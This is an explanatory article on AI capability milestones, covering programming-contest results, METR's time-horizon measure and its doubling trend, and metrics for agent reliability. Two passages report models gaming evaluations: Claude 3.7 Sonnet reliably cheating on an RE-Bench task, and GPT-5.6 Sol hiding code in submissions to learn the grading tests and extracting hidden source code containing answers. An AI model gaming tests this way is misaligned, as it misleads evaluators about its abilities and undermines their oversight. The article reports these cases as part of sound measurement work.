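# Milestones of AI capability: reliable agents, superhuman coding and superhuman AI research

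## What counts as a capability milestone

A capability milestone in artificial intelligence is a stated ability and a test for whether any AI system has it. Researchers, companies and forecasters use milestones to describe how far AI has advanced and how far it may still be from general superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters often name three abilities as signs that superintelligence is approaching: carrying out long tasks reliably without supervision, writing software better than the best human engineers, and doing AI research better than the best human researchers.

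A capability milestone depends as much on the test as on the ability. "AI can code" has been true in some sense for years, but people who agree on every fact can still disagree about it unless someone specifies which coding tasks, under what conditions and compared with whom.

AI companies train models, which are large neural networks that take in text, and often images, and produce text, including computer code. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act (open a file, run a program, search the web), receive the result and act again. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions.

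Harnesses can change results a great deal. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports tests of a model that Ginsburg and his colleagues trained for programming contests. On problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the world championship for secondary-school programmers, the model scored 291 points. With a harness that had it generate many solutions, evaluate them and refine them over several rounds, the same model scored 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. Most claims about what a model can do are claims about a model and a harness together.

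A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Interpreting a score usually requires a human baseline, meaning the result or time of people who did the same tasks under stated conditions. Whether an AI system beats the baseline can depend on those conditions, such as how long people had. For example, RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning engineering tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. According to *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the median person scored 0.12 on it after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI result at the time, about 0.6, was about five times the two-hour baseline but slightly below the eight-hour one.

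Benchmarks also become less informative over time. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. It is contaminated when its questions or answers were in a model's training material, so a high score may reflect memory. Live contests mostly avoid contamination because the organisers write new problems each time. In 2026, Ginsburg ran a larger system during the IOI itself, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. The system scored 535.4 out of 600, against 498.27 for the best human.

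### Three kinds of test

A benchmark score is usually the easiest evidence to collect. Anyone with access to the system and the tasks can repeat the measurement, and people can compare scores across years. The weakness is that the tasks differ from the work they stand for. Lifland and Jurkovic point out that RE-Bench tasks need little background knowledge and no familiarity with a large codebase, whereas engineers at AI companies have to work in very large ones.

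A more demanding test is whether a system could replace the people who now hold the job. The AI Futures Project uses this test for its "automated coder", a system able to replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The test covers work that benchmarks leave out, such as interpreting unclear requests, dealing with old, undocumented code, and recognising that a requested feature is a bad idea. The result also depends on the employer's costs and habits, so a company might keep its engineers for some time after a system could do their work.

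One can also measure how much AI speeds up work. The speed-up is the rate of progress with AI help divided by the rate without it. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, a speed-up of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on AI algorithms in one week as it would make in a week and a half without AI.

A milestone defined by a speedup must specify what is speeding up. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that agents good enough to saturate RE-Bench might make many AI researchers 50% more productive but speed up algorithmic progress by only about 15%, because experiments would still have to wait for computing power. These figures are illustrative and had not been measured, but they show how a company could truthfully report a large gain in its programmers' output while its research moved only a little faster.

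### Three meanings of "superhuman"

"Superhuman" can mean better than a typical professional, better than the best person in the world, or better than the best person while also being faster and cheaper. The third meaning has the largest practical consequences, because an employer could then run many copies at once.

Forecasters sometimes call a system superhuman without requiring its work to be better than a human's. Lifland and Jurkovic define a superhuman coder as a system that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, "while being much faster and cheaper". A system that wrote code only as good as that engineer's could meet this definition through its speed and price.

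The 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), held in Baku that September, help distinguish these meanings. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Computer Science Team Achieves Best-Ever Finish at Programming Contest World Finals*, teams of three students share a single computer and have five hours to solve a set of algorithmic problems. Only complete solutions count. On the final scoreboard from ICPC (2025), the winning team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 of the 12 problems, the last two minutes before the end, and none of the 139 teams solved problem C.

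OpenAI's system solved all 12 ICPC problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that an official ICPC judge evaluated its submissions in parallel with the students'. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), said that the system's first answer was correct on 11 problems and that it solved the hardest on its ninth submission. GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both proposed solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. The models could run their code but had no internet access, and OpenAI had not trained either of them specifically for the contest.

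The system was almost certainly better than a typical professional programmer at problems of this type. No professionals took the test, but few of them could keep up with the students who reach these finals. The system also beat the best team present, but that doesn't show it could beat the best person in the world, because the ICPC is for university students and many of the strongest contest programmers are too old to enter. Rohaninejad's account gives neither solving times nor a cost, so we can't tell whether the system was also faster and cheaper. Three students sharing one keyboard are also an odd comparison for a system that can work on many solutions at once.

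Google's entry shows that a system can be fast without solving the most problems. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, report that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems in a combined 677 minutes, including problem C within the first half hour. (The contest adds up the time taken on each solved problem, so totals can exceed its five-hour length.) The University of Tokyo also solved 10, with a total of 1,116 minutes on the ICPC scoreboard. St. Petersburg solved one more problem than either.

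Stronger evidence of how AI compares with the best person in the world came from the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo in July 2026. The 12 human finalists were among the world's best contest programmers, and Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system beat them in both divisions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system scored 8,300 points in the division for exact algorithms, while the runner-up scored 4,300. OpenAI sponsored the event, but it is hard to see how sponsorship could produce such a large gap.

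A single win can mislead, though. In December 2025 an agent from the Japanese start-up Sakana AI took first place in a four-hour AtCoder contest with more than 800 human entrants. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) adds that the agent's overall rating ranked it only 66th among active users, and that it had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests. It puts the cost of the winning run at about $1,300. That is around $325 an hour, which may not be less than a very good programmer would charge.

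All of these are contests with short, precisely stated problems, and a judge can mark each answer within minutes. A system could be superhuman at them, even in the most demanding sense, and still be a mediocre software engineer. Understanding AI wrote that 2026 was probably the last year in which humans had a realistic chance of winning, but also that human programmers "aren't obsolete".

### The sequence in AI 2027

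*AI 2027* arranges the milestones in an order:

1. **Agents that can be left alone:** AI systems take instructions as an employee would and make substantial changes to code on their own.
2. **Superhuman coders:** they do all the coding of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply, and so carry out experiments that people have chosen.
3. **Superhuman AI researchers:** they choose the experiments too, and do the whole of the research job.
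4. **Superintelligence:** AI systems far surpass the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

The first milestone, reliable agents, is defined more loosely than the others. The scenario describes the agents of 2025 as impressive in theory and unreliable in practice, but it sets no threshold at which they become reliable. The superhuman coder has a numerical definition, which Lifland and Jurkovic say covers "experiment implementation but not ideation/prioritization".

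The order of the milestones matters because AI research is a cycle in which someone picks a question, designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it and interprets the result. As long as agents need constant supervision, human attention limits how much of this cycle they can take over. Agents that can work unsupervised partly remove that limit, and superhuman coders would make writing the code very fast and cheap.

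At that point computing power becomes the main constraint, since a company can only run so many experiments at a time. The AI Futures Project expects further improvements in coding to matter less and less, and research taste to matter more. Research taste is skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort and at interpreting the results. A researcher with better taste learns more from the same number of experiments. This is why the sequence places the superhuman researcher after the coder, and why its authors expected the largest acceleration to follow the superhuman researcher. They also expected each step to bring the next one closer, because the systems would be working on their own successors.

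This order is tentative. Coding and research taste may well improve together. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the first superhuman coder would already have at least the taste of a median researcher at a leading AI company, so the step from coder to researcher could be short. It could also be long if computing power is a tight constraint or taste is hard to train. The AI Futures Project kept the same order in its later model, but acknowledges that data support only some of the model's parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The order is best read as a hypothesis about what limits AI research at each stage, which could be right even if all the forecast dates are wrong.

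### What makes a milestone useful

A milestone is useful to people outside an AI company only if they can observe it. Outsiders can observe contest results fairly well, but only in part. The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and accepted, but Lin and Cheng note that its review did not cover the system, the processes or the underlying model. Replacement and speed-ups are much harder to observe because they happen within companies, sometimes with systems that the public cannot yet use. Even insiders may not know how large a speed-up is. The AI Futures Project observes that many AI researchers claim AI is accelerating their work, but that the size of the effect is unclear.

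A milestone should also be hard to game. Lifland and Jurkovic left out two of the seven RE-Bench tasks for this reason. On one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, reliably cheated, and METR had not found a prompt that would stop it. On the other, a model could succeed by luck, so a harness that makes many attempts and keeps the best would inflate the score. Replacing human engineers is probably the hardest test to game, since a company that replaces its engineers with a worse system will soon notice.

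Finally, a milestone has to come early enough to act on. A milestone defined by replacement comes late, because AI would probably have been speeding up a company's research long before the company could do without its whole coding staff. Benchmarks give more warning but are easier to game and less like the real work.

A series of intermediate milestones, each strictly harder than the one before, can ease this trade-off. Lifland and Jurkovic set out such a series between RE-Bench and the superhuman coder. The first milestone requires a system to succeed at 80% of software projects that take a person about a month, with up to 20,000 lines of code, clear instructions and automatic checks on the result. The second moves to codebases of more than 500,000 lines, and the third removes the checks and gives only a vague description of what the project should deliver. Later milestones add several interacting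 projects, the actual work of a leading AI company, and finally the speed and cost of a superhuman coder.

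## Task length as a measure of autonomy

Lifland and Jurkovic's series of milestones begins with software projects that take a person about a month. Describing difficulty this way assumes that tasks that take a skilled person longer are also harder for an AI system. METR built its time horizon measure on that assumption. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and its chart of time horizons has become perhaps the best-known picture of AI progress.

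Task length is useful because it puts very different systems on one scale. Benchmarks saturate, and nobody can directly compare scores on an old benchmark with scores on its replacement. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that no single benchmark is both easy enough to register GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can write complex programs. METR was able to combine several benchmarks by measuring tasks in human working time.

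A two-hour time horizon describes how difficult an agent's tasks are, not how long the agent spends on them or can run before it breaks down. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

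### Timing people

Kwa and colleagues used 66 short tasks, each a single step of a software developer's work that takes a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and longer tasks from two benchmarks, HCAST and RE-Bench. METR has since enlarged the collection, and the current version, Time Horizon 1.1, dates from January 2026. Nearly all the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with precise instructions and a result that a program can score.

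METR then pays human contractors, whom it calls baseliners, to do most of the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, METR records two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took to do the task during quality checks.

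METR's contractors are new to the problem, whereas an engineer who has worked on a codebase for years already knows where things are and why the code was written that way, and may finish in a fraction of the time. METR acknowledges that its durations probably overestimate how long a professional would need for equivalent work in a familiar setting, and that a "two-hour task" is best understood as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. METR (2026) adds that top engineers, such as the staff of AI companies, would also be faster than its contractors. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports estimates of the gap between a generally skilled programmer and a specialist that go as high as tenfold.

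If the gap were tenfold, a system with a 12-hour horizon would succeed half the time at tasks that take a specialist 72 minutes. But if the gap were the same for tasks of every length, horizons would still grow at the same rate, because dividing them all by ten leaves the ratio between any two unchanged. Systems would reach a given horizon about a year later at the recent pace. The objection is therefore serious for estimating how much an agent can do for an expert today, but less so for forecasting.

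An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, although it is often based on only a few attempts. The reanalysis included the uncertainty in those times when estimating the horizons, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If the human times for every task were off in the same direction by the typical difference between people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

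The same reanalysis counted failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, and this raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If three people try a task and only the quickest finishes, using that person's time alone makes the task look easier than it is. METR excludes failures because its contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. That is reasonable, but the exclusion may make AI systems look a little less capable than they are.

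The trend itself could be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger contractors. Their speed would make the long tasks look shorter than they are, relative to the short ones, and the horizon would have grown faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

Witkin goes much further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers, and that its benchmark therefore provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He has a point about the sample, since an error by a factor of 2.3 in either direction is the difference between five hours and a day and a half. But changing the estimates of how long tasks take humans barely affects the doubling time, and most people who cite the chart are citing its slope.

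### From success rates to a horizon

To test a model, METR first combines it with a harness to form an agent, then tries the agent on a small set of practice tasks to find and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. METR then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger set, for around 1,000 runs in all. Software and human reviewers check the runs for cheating.

The next step is to fit a curve. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it as a logistic regression that predicts success from the logarithm of human completion time. In symbols:

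P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the curve passes through 50% at the horizon. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of task length lowers the odds of success by the same factor, whether from one hour to two or from eight hours to sixteen.

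Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, is an example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. These two numbers determine the whole curve. σ(x) reaches 0.8 when x is about 1.39, and ln(289/27) is about 2.37, so β is 1.39/2.37, or roughly 0.58. For a one-hour task, ln(289/60) is about 1.57. Multiplying by β gives 0.92, so the predicted success rate is σ(0.92), or about 71%. For an eight-hour task, it is about 43%.

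The formula also predicts a 22% success rate on tasks that take a person a 40-hour week. That figure is unreliable because it is largely an extrapolation from shorter tasks. METR had hardly any tasks of that length when it made the measurement.

Another common complaint stems from the gap between 289 minutes and 27. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the main weakness of generative AI has always been reliability, and that a chart based on 50% success does not address it.

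The value of a 50% success rate depends largely on how hard it is to notice a failure. Suppose a job takes a person four hours and an agent gets it right half the time. If checking the agent's work takes half an hour, a person who checks it and redoes the job when it is wrong spends two and a half hours on average, saving an hour and a half. If checking takes two hours, the agent saves no time. Automatic tests can check much programming work quickly, which is one reason coding agents became useful while they were still quite unreliable.

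A model's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean even odds on each task. METR examined how GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only with the mixed group. Users who could tell in advance which group a task was in would get far better than 50% reliability, but METR's data don't show whether users can do this.

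METR responds to complaints about the 50% threshold by saying that it also publishes 80% horizons and that the two trends are very similar. That holds over several years, though not for every model. When Opus 4.5 set its record at 50%, its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. The 80% horizons soon caught up, and on Naam's chart Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, has one of about four hours. METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

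### How fast the horizon has grown

GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates for later models: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted their data much better than a straight line, and also better than a hyperbola, which would have meant a rising growth rate. METR (2026) calculated several doubling times from the enlarged task collection of January 2026, and these depend heavily on the starting year.

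| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | about 7 months | about 3 times |
| 2019 to January 2026 | 196 days | about 4 times |
| 2023 to January 2026 | 131 days | about 7 times |
| 2024 to January 2026 | 89 days | about 17 times |

These differences in doubling time greatly affect forecasts. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours takes a little over seven doublings, which is less than two years at 89 days per doubling but more than four years at seven months per doubling.

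The horizon's doubling time is shorter when measured from a later starting year, so growth probably sped up around 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, its first "reasoning" model. AI companies have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The method works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and METR's tasks are of this kind.

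A short window also contains few record-setting models, and the newest of them are the hardest to measure. Between o1 and Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 40 minutes to 12 hours in 14 months, which by a rough calculation is a doubling about every 3.4 months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which gives doubling times from 4.8 months down to 2.1. Even the longest of these is shorter than seven months, so the acceleration looks real, though its size is uncertain.

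Errors in the human times can also make the trend look faster than it is. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes from open-source projects, using other people's estimates of the human times. They got a shorter doubling time, which they suspect comes from errors in those estimates. If annotators underestimate the times for easy tasks, weak models get horizons that are too short, and the rise from weak models to strong ones looks steeper than it was.

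A doubling of the time horizon may also not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. Difficulty was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. A system that could handle 3-minute tasks was therefore already close to handling 30-minute ones, while the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a factor of ten, was much harder.

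This mostly weakens an early part of the trend. The best models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, so on Fithian's account they gained less ability in those 21 months than the chart implies. The growth since o1 has been on the part of the scale where METR's assumption holds up, which if anything makes the recent acceleration look sharper.

### Running out of long tasks

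Measuring a horizon requires some tasks that the system can do and some that it can't. METR's original estimates relied mainly on tasks that took contractors eight hours or less, according to its February progress report (METR, 2026). Those tasks were long enough when the best models had one-hour horizons, but as models improved, the estimates came to depend on a few of the longest tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the leading models of the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably.

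The critique also points out that most of these 14 were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies train their models on for commercial reasons. A horizon that rises because of training on similar exercises may be a poor guide to how models perform on other kinds of long task, even if no company is trying to improve its results on METR's chart.

METR's enlarged task collection of January 2026 helped, but it also showed how much a horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. Those intervals were wide enough to contain changes as large as GPT-5's, whose horizon rose by more than half, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes.

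On 3 March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The penalty has little influence when a model has a good mix of successes and failures, but when a model has passed nearly every task, the data barely determine where the curve crosses 50%, and technical choices matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) put the effect at up to 20% for recent models. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

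A 20% correction is small beside an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that METR's David Rein insisted that "extremely noisy" was a literal description of that result. In May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Marcus objected that only the 50% version of the chart had stopped working, since Mythos Preview still failed often enough for its 80% horizon to be well within the measurable range. He is right, and the 80% horizon was probably the better number to quote for a model like this one.

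By June, cheating had become a bigger problem than the shortage of tasks. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests used to grade its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

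METR calculated the horizon under three scoring rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Every row uses the same model and the same runs. Counting the attempts as failures makes sense for judging whether the output is usable, but it may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

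METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.) By the summer of 2026, METR was therefore using the trend to interpret its measurement of a new model, when the measurement was supposed to show whether the trend continued. METR also thinks its prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat, so a better test might narrow the range.

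### Clean tasks and messy work

Even a perfectly precise horizon would describe only performance on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues list several ways these tasks differ from ordinary work. A program scores every result, which limits how open-ended a task can be. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks require it to be careful with a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. These difficulties are common in real jobs, and Lee adds that people often have to work out what the task is, revise the goal partway through, and then debate whether the result is good.

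Kwa and colleagues at METR rated their tasks on 16 factors that make work "messy", such as whether mistakes are irreversible and whether it is hard to tell if one has succeeded. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but their performance improved at a similar rate on messy and clean ones. METR's defence of the measure rests largely on this result. If messiness shortens a system's time horizon by a fixed proportion, the clean tasks still show how fast that horizon is growing.

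That defence has a limit, because even the messiest of these tasks had to be clean enough for a program to mark. When METR later had people judge agents' output as a whole instead of marking it automatically, performance dropped substantially. METR has also measured horizons in other fields and found similar exponential growth but very different levels. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A single number for a model's time horizon therefore refers to its horizon on well-specified software problems.

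The gap also appears inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By then, the best models' horizons on METR's tasks were many times longer. Naam concludes from such data that the famous charts are "wrong" as descriptions of real work. METR is unlikely to disagree that horizons overstate what AI systems can do in real work, since it says itself that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI system can do eight hours of a professional's job. They differ over the trend. Naam believes that the gap between benchmark tasks and real ones is widening, in which case progress on clean tasks would be a poor guide to progress on messy ones.

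### METR's update of November 2026

METR responded to these problems in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). METR had added tasks far longer than those in its earlier collection, along with open-ended tasks from AI research that depend on judgement.

Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal also reports that the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by about ten each year. This doubling time falls between METR's January figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

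The two numbers are consistent with the older ones. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Growth from 12 hours to 40 in seven months is a doubling about every four months. Naam also cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, based on Anthropic's internal capability index. This estimate is weaker support than it looks, because such a conversion assumes that the earlier relationship between index scores and horizons still holds, so it would give a figure close to the trend even if horizons had departed from it.

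Both numbers are press figures without confidence intervals, and for every leading model since Opus 4.5 the intervals have mattered more than the estimates. "About a week" is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Human completion times are also harder to measure for longer tasks. Timing several people on a two-hour task is cheap, but paying several specialists to spend weeks on the same problem is expensive, and some of them will fail. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates. If people misjudge long tasks more than short ones, the error changes the doubling time, which a uniform tenfold gap would not do. Kinniment and colleagues include robustness checks and an appendix of diagnostics. Fithian had urged people in October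 to read horizons alongside diagnostic plots, particularly once benchmarks grew to include longer tasks.

Models did poorly on the judgement tasks. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. METR designs evaluations itself, so the scorers knew what a useful one looks like. The task is also a fair sample of research taste, since the designer has to decide what is worth measuring and how a result could mislead. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

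Even so, METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the report that no design was useful. Perhaps a borderline design is one that a researcher could see the point of but would not bother to run. The same models that could finish a week of well-specified programming were still at best marginal at designing evaluations, which METR's own staff do as part of their jobs.

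Trends are harder to measure with these results than with time horizons. No program can mark an evaluation design, so each score is somebody's opinion, and a rating like "borderline above the bar" has no obvious equivalent in hours. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

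## Reliable agents: definition and measures

A time horizon summarises an agent by how often it succeeds, but two agents that succeed equally often can be very different to work with. Suppose agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task, while agent B always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. Both have an average success rate, or accuracy, of 90%. Users can learn over time which tasks not to give agent B, but agent A can fail at any task, including one it did correctly the day before.

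Reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely an agent behaves, as distinct from its accuracy. The simplest way to measure part of it is to run each task several times. Programmers who test code-writing models often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Yao, Shinn and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, pass^k ("pass hat k"), in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed, averaged over tasks.

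Over eight runs, agent A has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or about 43%, and a pass@8 of almost 100%. Agent B scores 90% on both. Agent A is therefore the better choice when the user can check each run, as automatic tests often allow for code, and retry until one passes. A customer asking for a refund gets one answer and has nothing to compare it with, so pass^k is the more relevant measure.

Estimating pass^k takes only a few runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimated pass^2 is 60%.

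Real agents are somewhere between A and B. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran 50 benchmark tasks repeatedly under identical conditions. Results varied between runs on 18% of the tasks for one model and on 46% for another, though part of this gap may be because the models started from different mixes of passed and failed tasks. Yet every model's average score over all tasks moved by 0.03 or less, because the gains and losses cancelled out.

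### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Repeated runs measure only consistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account, drawing on how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries define reliability. The paper divides reliability into four dimensions and twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores better. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores of the 15 models the team tested, averaged over two benchmarks.

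| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Range across 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in the same proportions | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | How steady the cost and time of a task are | 0.68–0.81 |
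| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | How much accuracy survives a change in data formats or tool interfaces | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | How much accuracy survives a rewording of the instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures | 0.54–0.75 |
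| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they happen | 0.39–0.88 |

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half the runs succeed. Agent B scores 1 overall, and agent A scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64.

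No agent with 90% accuracy can score lower than agent A, because the average of a set of squared numbers is never smaller than the square of the numbers' average. The lowest possible score is 0.96 at 99% accuracy and 0 at 50%. High accuracy therefore guarantees high consistency, but an agent with low accuracy can also be highly consistent, since one that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate model on the tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time and has the fifth-highest outcome consistency.

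Each robustness metric is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1. A model whose accuracy falls from 50% to 48% when its tools sometimes fail scores 0.96, even though it fails half its tasks under normal conditions.

For predictability, the experimenters asked each agent after every task how confident it was that it had succeeded. Calibration is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for deciding which results to check. The Brier score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is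 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

The overall reliability score is a plain average:

Reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3

Consistency and robustness are themselves averages of their metrics, and predictability is the Brier score. Safety stays outside. Its score follows the usual engineering formula for risk, the probability of a violation times its expected severity:

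Safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm)

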